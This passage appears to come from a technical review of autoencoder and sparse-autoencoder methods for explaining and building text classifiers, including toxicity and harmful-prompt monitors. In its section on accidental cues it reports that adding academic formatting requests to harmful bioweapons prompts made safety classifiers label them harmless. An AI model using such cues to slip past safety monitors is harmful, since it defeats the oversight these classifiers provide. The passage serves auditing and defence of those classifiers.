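Pred gives the classifier's score for each label. The first term falls as another label's score overtakes that of t₀, and stops falling once the lead reaches κ. The next two terms keep δ small and confined to a few pixels. The last term, the reconstruction error of the altered input, steers the search away from unnatural inputs.

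Dhurandhar and colleagues call the result a pertinent negative, meaning something whose absence is necessary for the label. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the digit into a 5. They also search for a pertinent positive, a minimal part of the input that is enough for the label. They did not use the autoencoder for brain scans, because they had too few scans, or for invoices, because every allowed combination of values was reasonable.

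Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, show that the reconstruction penalty can accept an altered input that doesn't resemble its new class. Suppose a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone pushes the estimate above that. The altered house resembles houses in general, but it is still too small to resemble the expensive ones. Similarly, a search with the reconstruction penalty turned a 5 into a "3" that still looked like a 5. The autoencoder had learned from all the digits, so the penalty didn't rule out an image that looked like the wrong one.

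They therefore add a term that pulls the altered input towards the desired class:

L_proto = θ‖ENC(x₀ + δ) − proto_j‖₂²

ENC is the autoencoder's encoder. The prototype proto_j is the average code of the K examples nearest to x₀ among those the classifier assigns to class j. The search uses whichever other class has the nearest prototype.

To score the results, they trained one autoencoder on the new class i and another on the original class t₀, and compared how well each rebuilt the counterfactual x′:

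IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_i(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_t₀(x′)‖² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower score means that x′ looks more like the new class. The false "3" scored 1.81. Over 1,500 counterfactuals of handwritten digits for each version of the loss, the average was 1.56 with neither term, 1.36 with the reconstruction penalty and 1.16 with the prototype term. Even the best version averaged 1.10, so the original class's autoencoder still tended to rebuild the counterfactuals slightly better.

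IM1 measures resemblance to a class, so it measures plausibility. The false "3" may be an ugly picture, but the classifier did label it a 3, and anyone studying the classifier's behaviour should know that. If deleting a full stop makes a toxicity classifier accept a comment, a search that penalises unnatural text might miss this and rewrite the insult instead. Both changes flip the label, so both accurately describe the classifier's behaviour, but only the deletion shows that punctuation can wrongly change its decision.

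The version that scored 1.10 had no prediction term. The classifier labelled the examples behind the prototypes and confirmed that the label had changed, but its gradients did not guide the search. The autoencoder's latent space largely determined what changed, so the change may not reliably show which features the classifier uses.

### Passing relevance back to the code

The latent units can also receive scores without a search. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, put the decoder in front of the classifier and add back whatever the reconstruction has lost:

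r = x − D(h)

output = C(D(h) + r)

The classifier therefore receives the exact original image, and its prediction stays the same. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Kobayashi and colleagues used to trace an autoencoder's error to its inputs, then divides the classifier's output among the latent units. In one example, a classifier sorted photographs of faces into male and female, and the latent code had ten numbers. Changing the two most relevant numbers appeared to alter the length and style of the hair.

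Adding r back removes the decoder's distortions from the prediction but not from the explanation. If the classifier relied on an earring that the code cannot represent, the earring is in r, which is constant, so no latent unit gets a score for it. A substitution test with D(h) would show how much the decision depends on r.

### When the decoder changes too much

Latent changes are hard to interpret because one unit can affect several properties of the input. *LeapFactual* (2025) explains that ordinary generative models mix class information with all other information in the same latent space. A step that makes a comment less hostile may also make it shorter and more formal, and any of these changes could lower the toxic logit.

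Editing the text directly can also change several patterns at once. *UNMASK* (2026) generates counterfactual texts to test whether a classifier depends on superficial patterns. One rewrite meant to remove a contrast between extreme words such as "always" and "never" also removed three other patterns, including a negation. If the prediction changes after such a rewrite, it is unclear which of the four patterns mattered.

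A decoder may also replace rare expressions with common ones. Mollas and colleagues give examples of text messages that their decoder reconstructed from unchanged codes. One test message lost "each", "even", "never" and "reason" and gained "for", "it" and "the". A training message gained "not". A decoder for online comments could similarly lose a rare slur or a dialect phrase, and the explanation would then leave out the word that triggered the label.

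The simplest check is to start with a substitution test on the unchanged code. If h is the original code, h′ the altered one and f the logit difference, the total change splits into two parts:

f(D(h′)) − f(x) = [f(D(h)) − f(x)] + [f(D(h′)) − f(D(h))]

The first bracket is the effect of decoding, and the second is the effect of altering the code. Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 for the original comment, 0.8 for its plain reconstruction and −0.5 for the altered version. The label flips, but decoding accounts for 1.2 of the 2.5 drop. A reference autoencoder can help explain the loss from decoding, as it does for ClaDec.

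*MUtE* (2026) changes the gender in the embeddings (vector representations) of short biographies and decodes them into text. For comparison, it also decodes the embeddings of true counterfactuals, texts that really differ in gender. Any distortion that appears in both sets probably comes from the decoder. For a toxic comment, a researcher could make the same comparison by writing a polite version by hand, then encoding and decoding it.

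Another check is to encode the decoded variant again and see whether the result matches the altered code. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) builds a similar cycle into training. Its model, CADET, splits the code of a post into factors that include the writer's motivation and the style of expression. It flips the style, decodes the post, encodes it again, flips the style back and penalises any difference from the original text. A further term requires the hate prediction to stay the same when the style flips:

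L_cf = ‖C_h(z_m) − C_h(z_m^cf)‖²

where z_m is the motivation factor, z_m^cf is the same factor after the flip, and C_h is the hate classifier. If the flip changed only the style, the two factors would be identical and the loss would be zero, so the term matters only when the factors are entangled.

CADET uses latent counterfactuals to train a new detector that ignores style. To explain an existing classifier, a researcher could feed it the decoded posts with flipped styles and measure the change in its logit. A large change would suggest that the classifier relies on style, provided the cycle shows that the rest of the post was preserved.

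The most direct check is to change only the suggested word in the original text, as with "sleeping" in Pfeiffer and colleagues' rewrites. Mihaila and colleagues automate something close to this by keeping most of the words unchanged and using a language model to fill only the chosen gaps, so the text stays fluent. LLiMe, the method they compare against, lets the language model paraphrase freely, which can change vocabulary, syntax and tone together. LLiMe also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful and offensive posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

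On 50 posts from HateXplain, the word ranking from Mihaila and colleagues' method agreed best with the human highlights, scoring 0.627 against 0.480 for LLiMe and 0.336 for LIME. A random ranking would score 0.5. Noise from broken text should push a ranking towards 0.5, so it does not easily explain on its own why LIME scored lower. The scores also measure plausibility, where the method has an advantage because Mihaila and colleagues refined the language model's instructions on other HateXplain posts, and because a language model has already learned which words people find offensive.

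## Sparse features inside a trained text classifier

Deleting a word from a comment can show that the word affects a classifier's output, but not what the classifier computed from it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the classifier's activations can reveal part of that computation. If those activations feed directly into a linear output layer, simple algebra gives each latent feature's contribution to the logit.

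### Training on stored activations

The researcher freezes the trained classifier, picks a layer, runs many texts through the network and stores that layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then learns to reconstruct them. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) did this with a detector of AI-generated text, which they made by fine-tuning the language model Gemma 2 2B. They started from the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on the original Gemma's activations, and continued training them on the detector's activations.

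In a classifier, it matters which tokens the SAE is trained on. A BERT-style classifier computes its label from the special token's final activation, so a last-layer feature that is active only on the word "idiot" cannot affect the label. A feature in an earlier layer that is active only on that word can still affect the label, because later layers pass information from the words to the special token.

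Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, therefore trained their SAEs on one vector per text. For BERT and a similar model they used the special token, and for five larger language models the token just before the label. This leaves little training data. One of their four tasks, recognising offensive tweets, had about 12,000 training tweets. The SAEs trained on 10 million vectors, so each tweet was used roughly 800 times. Le Bail and colleagues blame this repetition for features that became active on a large share of texts, on average between 18% and 45% depending on the classifier. A feature active on almost half of all tweets is unlikely to represent anything as specific as a threat.

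Small classifiers are common in moderation and security, but most research on SAEs uses larger models. In *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*, Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) applied techniques developed for large general-purpose models to classifiers fine-tuned for hate speech and deepfake detection. They report meaningful concept explanations, but also critical obstacles to useful application. In *Training Sparse Autoencoders on Prompt-Guard*, a course project at ETH, Finke and Zollikofer (2025) trained SAEs on Prompt-Guard-86M, a small classifier for jailbreak prompts (attempts to bypass a language model's safety training), and published the code and weights.

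### Naming a feature

Training produces numbered features, which researchers usually name by reading the texts that activate them most. SAEfarer, the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built around their news-topic classifier, shows users the most strongly activating tokens with a few words on either side. One feature was active on mentions of Nintendo's Wii and DS consoles, another on discussions of hostages, and another on emotions in financial news.

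A feature's strongest activations can make it look more specific than it is. One feature's strongest activations were all about nuclear weapons, but weaker ones included sending troops to Afghanistan, and Kerrigan and colleagues suggest that these relate to international conflict more broadly. Another feature's strongest activations were about the Space Shuttle, but weaker ones included the verb "shuttled" and a comparison with something "from the USS Enterprise". Kerrigan and colleagues take this to be the aircraft carrier, but the article was labelled science and technology, so it could equally be the starship from *Star Trek*, and a snippet of about ten words isn't enough to tell. A moderator therefore can't assume that a comment contains a threat just because a feature named "threat" is weakly active on it.

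Dugan and colleagues automated the naming of features and sampled weak activations as well as strong ones. For each feature, they sorted documents into bins by its highest activation in each document, with an extra bin for documents where it was inactive. A language model read ten snippets from across the bins, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote a description of at most 20 words. Given the description and 50 documents, the same model then predicted each document's bin. The description's score was the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins. Dugan and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 to select features for a new classifier.

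A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but it doesn't show whether the feature affects the label. The description "mentions a cat" could score 1 in a toxicity classifier even if mentions of cats have no effect on its labels. Using the same model to write and test the description is also a weakness, since a phrase that works for the model might mislead a person.

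Le Bail and colleagues use a separate network to turn the texts that activate a feature into vectors, then measure their average similarity, which avoids using a language model as the judge. This measure probably favours features that represent topics over those that represent other clear concepts, such as "contains a quotation". Comments about immigration resemble each other, while comments containing a quotation may have nothing else in common.

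### Splitting the logit

Let h be the activation that enters a linear output layer. As before, w is the difference between the weight vectors of the two labels, so the logit difference is z = w·h + b. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation as its SAE reconstruction plus an error:

h = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ + b_dec + e

Here fⱼ is the activation of feature j, dⱼ is its decoder direction (the vector that the decoder multiplies by fⱼ), b_dec is the decoder's constant vector and e is the reconstruction error. In their SAEs, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Substituting this expression into the formula for z gives

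z = Σⱼ fⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·e + (w·b_dec + b)

Each feature contributes its activation times the product of its decoder direction with the output weights. Inactive features contribute zero, so an SAE with K = 8 has at most eight nonzero feature terms to read.

Take a comment that quotes someone calling the members of an ethnic group idiots. These are invented numbers for a toxicity classifier:

| Term | Activation fⱼ | w·dⱼ | Contribution |
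|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 4 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Group name | 3 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Quotation | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Reconstruction error | | | +0.7 |
| Constants | | | −1.5 |
| Logit difference | | | 1.2 |

A logit difference of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.77 for "toxic". Without the group-name feature, the logit difference is 0 and the probability is 0.50, so the feature's contribution equals the classifier's entire margin in favor of "toxic". If the insult feature were removed instead, the probability would be 0.31.

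The error term contributes 0.7, more than half of the final 1.2, and has no label. It may also contain information about the group, in which case removing the group-name feature would leave that information in place.

The split is exact for any set of decoder directions, including random ones, because the error term includes whatever the features miss. Two SAEs trained on the same classifier can give different lists of contributions, each adding up to 1.2. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the features are named correctly, or that the classifier computes with these features rather than others.

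Removing the feature measures how much one component of the final activation counts towards the label. The resulting probability of 0.50 may differ from the classifier's output for the same comment with the group's name deleted, because deleting a word changes the activations from the first layer onwards. For example, the insult feature might be weaker when the insult no longer targets an ethnic group. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier responds to the name has to edit the comment.

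The result also depends on what value replaces the feature's activation. Setting it to zero is simplest, but for some tests Marks and colleagues set features to their average values instead. If the group-name feature's average activation were 0.5, it would still contribute 0.2 and the probability would be 0.55.

### When nonlinear layers follow

Standard BERT classifiers pass the final activation of the special [CLS] token through another layer, with a nonlinear tanh function, before applying the output weights. An SAE attached anywhere before that layer can't split the output score exactly into separate feature contributions, because each feature's effect depends on which others are active.

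The alternative is ablation. The researcher subtracts one feature from the activation, leaves the other features and the error in place, and runs the remaining layers g again:

effectⱼ = g(h − fⱼdⱼ) − g(h)

With a linear output layer, this is just the feature's contribution with the sign reversed, or −1.2 for the group name. With nonlinear layers, it has to be recomputed for every feature and every comment, which takes a long time for thousands of features. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate it from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature's activation changes:

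effectⱼ ≈ −fⱼ · ∂g/∂fⱼ

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the features at once. The estimate can fail badly where the output has levelled off. Suppose that the later layers compute

g = 3 · min(f, 1) − 1

so that an insult feature f raises the logit difference until it reaches 1 and has no further effect. At f = 2 the logit difference is 2. Ablating the feature lowers it to −1, a drop of 3, but the gradient at f = 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero as well.

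Another method, based on integrated gradients, takes more computation because it averages the gradient over several points between the original activation and zero. Here the gradient is 3 on half of that path and 0 on the other half, so the average is 1.5. Multiplying by −2 gives the correct effect of −3. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, Marks and colleagues found that the single gradient was accurate for most components but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They used the average of ten gradients instead.

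Even exact ablation can miss a cause when several features do the same job. Suppose that a comment activates two insult features, each at 1, and the later layers compute

g = 3 · min(f₁ + f₂, 1) − 1

Removing either feature alone leaves the logit difference at 2, but removing both lowers it to −1. Someone who ablated the features one at a time would conclude that the insults played no part in the decision.

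### Ablation in trained classifiers

Le Bail and colleagues reduced each SAE to 20 features chosen for the task and replaced the classifier's original activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Averaged over their four datasets, BERT kept 97.4% of its predictions, and Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, kept 88.9%. Removing one feature from the reconstruction then changed the label of only 2.0% of the texts on which that feature was active for BERT, compared with 16.0% for Llama.

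They counted only the texts on which a feature was active because an average over all texts hides the effect of rare features. If a slur feature is active on 1% of comments and removing it flips the label of half of those comments, the flip rate over all comments is 0.5%.

Le Bail and colleagues also left out the error term, because they removed features from the reconstruction rather than from the original activation. In the worked comment, the logit difference without the error is 0.5, and removing the group-name feature lowers it to −0.7, which flips the label. With the error kept, the difference only falls from 1.2 to 0. The feature contributes 1.2 in both cases, so whether removing it flips the label depends on the starting difference.

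Their own method, ClassifSAE, changes the training. A small linear classifier learns to reproduce the original classifier's labels from a subset of the SAE's features, which encourages the SAE to put information relevant to the label there. A penalty discourages features from being active on more than 10% of texts. They compared it with HI-Concept, an earlier method that is not an SAE and whose training directly rewards concepts for changing the classifier's predictions. These are the averages for BERT:

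| Method | Predictions kept | Labels flipped by removing a feature | Texts that activate a feature | Similarity of those texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 20.4% | 0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 9.5% | 0.45 |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 39.2% | 0.18 |

Similarity is on a standardised scale, where higher values mean the texts have more in common. HI-Concept flips the most labels, but its concepts are active on more texts, and those texts have less in common.

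A high flip rate doesn't make an explanation more informative. A single feature pointing exactly along w would carry everything in the activation that affects the logit difference. Removing it would flip many labels, but it could only be described accurately as "what the classifier calls toxic". A more useful explanation might divide the same evidence among separate features for insults, group names and quotations, none of which would flip many labels if removed alone.

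Redundant features may also explain some of the ordinary SAE's low flip rate. On a news classifier based on Pythia-1B, Le Bail and colleagues assigned each feature to a class and removed growing shares of each class's features. Removing smaller shares lowered accuracy less for the ordinary SAE than for ClassifSAE, but removing all of a class's features lowered it about equally for both. They attribute this to stronger correlations among the ordinary SAE's features.

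Marks and colleagues used ablation to repair a classifier. Gender perfectly predicted profession in their training data on professors and nurses, so the classifier could learn either one. On balanced data, its output matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. A person then inspected the features that influenced the output and judged which were irrelevant to profession. Removing those features raised the match with profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Retraining the classifier afterward raised the match with profession to 93.1%.

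The person chose the features by their apparent meaning, and removing them had the effect that this meaning predicted. This is much better evidence than a convincing name. A moderation team could try the same with group-name features in a toxicity classifier, and measure whether harmless comments that mention the group get lower scores while real attacks on it are still caught. The team would also need to remove other features for comparison.

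### Ranking features by the labels they accompany

Kerrigan and colleagues' SAE has 6,144 features, too many to inspect by hand, so SAEfarer ranks them. For each feature, it collects the articles in which at least one token activates the feature and builds a confusion matrix, a table that counts each combination of true and predicted label. The user picks a combination, and the tool ranks the features by the share of their articles with that combination. Choosing "Business" as the predicted label and "Sci/Tech" as the true one brings up features that accompany that mistake. Users can also rank features by how often the classifier predicts a given topic or makes any error.

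Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five PhD students whose research relates to machine learning interpretability. Each student had a two-hour video session, with 30 minutes to explore the news classifier. The students gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good", and generally found the rankings helpful.

Some participants had doubts about the features. They could not interpret some of them and could not activate others with their own texts. One participant said that the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". The snippets may be part of the problem, because a token's activation depends on the whole article and copying a few words may not reproduce it. Participants also wanted to read full articles, since for some features with high error rates they could not tell whether the classifier or the dataset's label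 was wrong.

Most participants wanted to see all the features active on one text, which is necessary to explain a single decision. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest improving the SAEs by trying different sizes and levels of sparsity, using newer designs, and ignoring padding tokens, which are added to make texts the same length. The complaints of the five participants are a reasonable guide to what to fix, but the study did not test whether the features affect the classifier's labels.

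The rankings are correlations, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge, and a correlation can have the opposite sign from the feature's effect on the classifier. Suppose the quotation feature from the worked example is active on 100 comments, 80 of which quote insults so strong that the classifier labels the comments toxic anyway. A ranking by predicted label would show that 80% of the feature's comments are labeled toxic, and a user might take quotation marks as evidence for toxicity, even though the feature lowers the logit difference on all 100 comments. A feature whose direction is at right angles to w could rank just as high while contributing nothing to the logit difference.

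A barely active feature also counts as much as a strongly active one in the rankings. Kerrigan and colleagues propose giving more weight to high activations, which tend to be less noisy. That might remove some irrelevant articles from the counts, but the result would still be a correlation.

*UNMASK* shows with measurements that a classifier may not use a pattern that correlates with a label, though it studies patterns in the text instead of SAE features. In a natural language inference dataset, the odds that a sentence pair is labeled "contradicts" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs. Tests with counterfactual texts showed that BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns and RoBERTa on six. Both models had learned from the same data, so correlations in the data could not have revealed this difference.

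SAEfarer's rankings are still a quick way to choose which features to ablate. Where a linear output layer follows, splitting the logit by feature gives a better ranking with almost no extra computation. The researcher can sort features by their average contribution, fⱼ(w·dⱼ), over the comments that activate them. The quotation feature would then rank among those that count against "toxic", and a feature whose direction is at right angles to w would score zero.

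## Harmful-content classifiers built on autoencoder features

Splitting a logit into feature contributions explains a classifier that already exists. Researchers also use sparse features to build new classifiers. They run a comment through a general language model, record which SAE features it activates, and train a small linear model to predict the label from those features. If Fⱼ is the value of feature j for the comment and βⱼ is its learned weight, the logit is

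z = b + Σⱼ βⱼFⱼ

The linear model's score has no error term, because the linear model never receives the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. The terms βⱼFⱼ are therefore a complete account of how it turned the features into a score. This account leaves out how a large neural network computes those features, and a feature named "insult" may be active for reasons that its name doesn't cover.

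A classifier built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features doesn't explain how another classifier makes its decisions, even if the two usually agree. Suppose a platform uses a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and a researcher trains a feature-based classifier that gives the same label as RoBERTa to 95% of comments. This could happen even if RoBERTa reacts to trigger words and the new classifier to hostility, because most toxic comments contain both. To learn about RoBERTa, the researcher would have to train the SAE on RoBERTa's own activations, then remove features from those activations and see how RoBERTa's labels change.

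### Turning many tokens into one list

A comment of 40 tokens produces 40 activations, and the SAE turns each into its own list of feature values. The linear model needs a single list per comment, so researchers pool the values over the tokens. If fⱼₜ is the value of feature j at token t and the comment has n tokens, the usual choices are

last token: Fⱼ = fⱼₙ

maximum: Fⱼ = maxₜ fⱼₜ

sum: Fⱼ = Σₜ fⱼₜ

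Suppose an insult feature has a value of 4 on "idiot", 3 on "moron" and 0 everywhere else. If the comment ends in a full stop, Fⱼ is 0 with the last token, 4 with the maximum and 7 with the sum. Using the last token works only if the language model has carried the relevant information to that position. The sum grows with text length, so weak activations on many tokens can outweigh a strong one on a single token.

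The final stage is usually logistic regression, which turns the logit z into a probability. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets most of them to zero, leaving fewer features to inspect. Some systems instead use a rule, such as flagging the comment if any of ten chosen features is active.

The natural baseline for these classifiers is a linear probe on the raw activations of the same language model. The probe takes less compute because it doesn't require training a sparse autoencoder, but its weights apply to thousands of activation values that have no descriptive labels.

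### Anthropic's bioweapons prompts

In an early test at the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2024 as *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set of human prompts. They used a small 18-layer model and then Claude 3 Sonnet, whose sparse autoencoder (SAE) had a million features. The SAEs' training data included extra biology text.

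On the synthetic prompts, classifiers that used each feature's maximum activation matched or slightly outperformed those that used raw activations. On the human prompts, using the last token worked better than using the maximum, and with Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better than features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that taking the maximum may have made the classifier overfit the synthetic data, because it makes about 100 times as many features active per prompt. The human prompts are presumably closer to what a deployed filter would receive, so the features' small loss there may matter more than their small gains on the synthetic prompts.

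Classifiers built on features did better than those built on raw activations on one difficult set, in which synthetic prompts had been translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as strings of characters. The AUC was 0.96 for features and 0.90 for raw activations. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5.

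Bricken and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as probes trained on the features or the full activations. So the part of the activations that this SAE failed to reconstruct contained most of the information a classifier needs to recognise a harmful prompt. They guess that shrinkage left a small remnant of every feature in the error. Where the features did worse than the raw activations, adding the error probe's output as an input eliminated the difference. But that input doesn't correspond to a named feature, so a classifier that relies on it is not fully interpretable.

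### Four comparisons from 2025

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features help a classifier recognise harmful requests that differ from its training data. They expected a probe restricted to a few features to generalise better because it would ignore accidental cues. Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, harmless ones from Alpaca, and several jailbreaks. The hardest test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from training. Some of these examples were harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

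A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.999 on this test. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, and they were nearly perfect on new examples from the same sources. But their performance dropped more than the raw probe's on unfamiliar examples. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

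Smith and colleagues then trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions. Compared with probes on the original activations, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. Because a probe trained on reconstructions can adapt to their distortions, the drop probably means that the SAE discarded useful information. Testing on familiar data alone would have missed almost all of this loss.

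Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks that ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar. They concentrated on conditions in which SAE features might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted test data. For ordinary conditions, few examples and unbalanced classes, they selected the method that did best on validation data for each task, as a practitioner might. Adding SAE probes to the five existing methods brought no meaningful improvement. In ordinary conditions, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance dropped slightly.

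Results from OpenAI are more mixed. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) used activations from a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for categories of restricted content. For harassment and violence, a probe on the maximum of each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature beat a probe on the last token's raw activation. They also tested a "prompted" probe, which used the last token's activation after a question was added asking whether the passage contained harassment. This probe learned from fewer examples than the SAE probe, and the two performed about equally with plenty of data. However, the prompted probe needs an additional run of the language model, while the SAE probe can reuse activations the model has already computed.

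The best result for features comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They summed each feature over all the tokens of a text, then set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. On toxic texts in several languages, logistic regression on these values had an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations.

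| Study | Task | Features | Baseline on raw activations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Bioweapons prompts | Maximum over tokens | Last token or maximum | Features level or slightly ahead on synthetic data, slightly behind on human data |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent, new jailbreaks | 1 to 50 features | Linear probe | Baseline ahead |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied tasks | Up to 128, last token | Five methods, last token | Features win on 2.2% of tasks |
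| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment, violence | 1,000, maximum over tokens | Last token | Features ahead |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment, violence | 1,000, maximum over tokens | Last token after a question | Baseline ahead with little data, level with more |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Multilingual toxicity | All, summed, then 0 or 1 | Last token | Features ahead by about 0.05 F1 |

### Why the results disagree

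Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Gallifant and colleagues' features covered the whole text, while their raw-activation probe used only the last token. An insult near the start of a long comment could therefore be available to the feature-based classifier but faint or absent in the probe's input. The difference of 0.05 combines the effects of using features and using more tokens.

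Kantamneni and colleagues separated the two effects on 60 of their tasks. When they took the maximum of each feature over all tokens and kept the last-token baseline, features won 19.6% of the time instead of 2.2%. They then gave the baseline a way to use all the tokens as well:

score = Σₜ aₜ(v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

Here hₜ is the raw activation at token t, and q and v are learned vectors. The weights aₜ, which depend on q, determine how much each token counts, and v scores its content. When this baseline was included, SAE features won only 8.7% of the time, even though the SAE probes could also choose between the last token and the maximum. More than half of the features' apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

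Bricken and colleagues built their baseline by taking the maximum of each number in the raw activation across all tokens. This is a poor way to pool raw activations, because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. The result combines the 17th number from one token with the 18th from another and may not resemble any activation the model produces. An SAE feature is meant to stand for one concept, so its maximum measures the strongest sign of that concept anywhere in the text. Tillman and Mossing confirmed that taking the maximum helped with SAE features and hurt with raw activations.

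Features can also fail under distribution shift. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, where it wasn't active on the phrase at all. The feature's name was accurate and it didn't rely on an accidental cue, but it represented the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. A toxicity classifier built on such features would miss the same insult in another language.

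Tillman and Mossing also saw SAE probes generalise poorly from English to other languages, and Gallifant and colleagues' classifiers lost 15–20% of their F1 score when trained on English and tested on another language. Bricken and colleagues' results on translated prompts suggest the opposite. Their SAE's training data included a large share of biology text, which may have given it broader features for that subject, but they tested only one subject and nobody outside Anthropic has their data.

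The amount of training data explains less of the difference between these results. Scarce data should favour features, because a probe with few inputs is less likely to overfit. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and found no average benefit from features at any size. Gallifant and colleagues varied the training set from a tenth of their data to all of it and report higher scores for features across that range, so a shortage of data does not explain their result. An easy task also limits what a comparison can reveal. On Smith and colleagues' test, the baseline had an AUC of 0.999, so features had almost no room to improve on it.

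When only accuracy matters, a probe on raw activations is the better starting point, provided it can use all the tokens or the model has already gathered the relevant information in the last token. Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority because of their results and similar work elsewhere.

### Accidental cues in the training data

Features have been more useful for exposing flaws in the data. Bricken and colleagues read through the most important features of their bioweapons classifier and found one with a large negative weight, which counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. It was active on academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit or italic headings, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. In three of the synthetic datasets, the feature was active on 10–15% of the prompts, most of them harmless, so the classifier had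 learned a real pattern in its training data that would not hold elsewhere.

The researchers then tested whether the pattern affected decisions. They took 300 harmful prompts that the classifiers had recognised and added three kinds of formatting request, producing 900 altered prompts. The classifiers labelled almost all of these harmless. So did the classifier trained on raw activations instead of features, which had learned the cue even though no one could see it in the weights. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the input and observed the prediction, and it isn't limited to classifiers that use features.

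For comparison, they looked for a cue by inspecting the raw-activation classifier directly. They took the activations with the largest weights and read the prompts on which those activations were highest. These prompts suggested that polite phrases of thanks might be a cue, but the classifier still classified most harmful prompts correctly when such phrases were added, so this weakness was much less serious than the one they had found using the autoencoder features.

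Removing the academic-formatting feature and retraining lowered accuracy on most of the synthetic test sets but did not change it on the human prompts. Auditors can expect such a drop when the test data contain the same accidental cue as the training data, because a classifier that stops using the cue will score worse on them even though it has improved.

Smith and colleagues similarly found that one of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to represent question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, so only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This also helped the raw-activation probe, which would presumably have learned the same cues, so the comparison understates what the features contributed.

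Such cues can also be found without an SAE. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE feature for punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. That check takes little effort, but a probe has a single direction, so the strongest cue may hide the others, while separate features can reveal several cues at once.

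### Limiting what a classifier can use

Finding a cue is more useful if the developer can stop the classifier from relying on it. One way is to correct the data. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose another in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*. They first train an SAE on general text, then on texts from the task. Features that are never active on the task's texts would otherwise be wasted, so the second round trains them to reconstruct what the active features miss. A language model then reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and uses written guidelines to decide whether the feature is "unintended", meaning that it should not affect the label.

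The final classifier is still a model of the raw activation, so it doesn't suffer from the SAE's reconstruction error. The unintended features enter only through its training loss, which in outline is

Loss = classification loss + γ · Σ_c similarity(θ, d_c)

Here θ is the classifier's weight vector, d_c is the direction of unintended feature c, and γ sets how strictly training limits the overlap between the two. If θ is at right angles to d_c, adding more of the feature to the activation doesn't change the logit.

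Wu and colleagues report that the method helped classifiers generalise on three tasks: detecting toxic intentions in messages to chatbots, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and diagnosing diseases. For toxicity, the method automates what Marks and colleagues did by hand when they removed gender features from a profession classifier.

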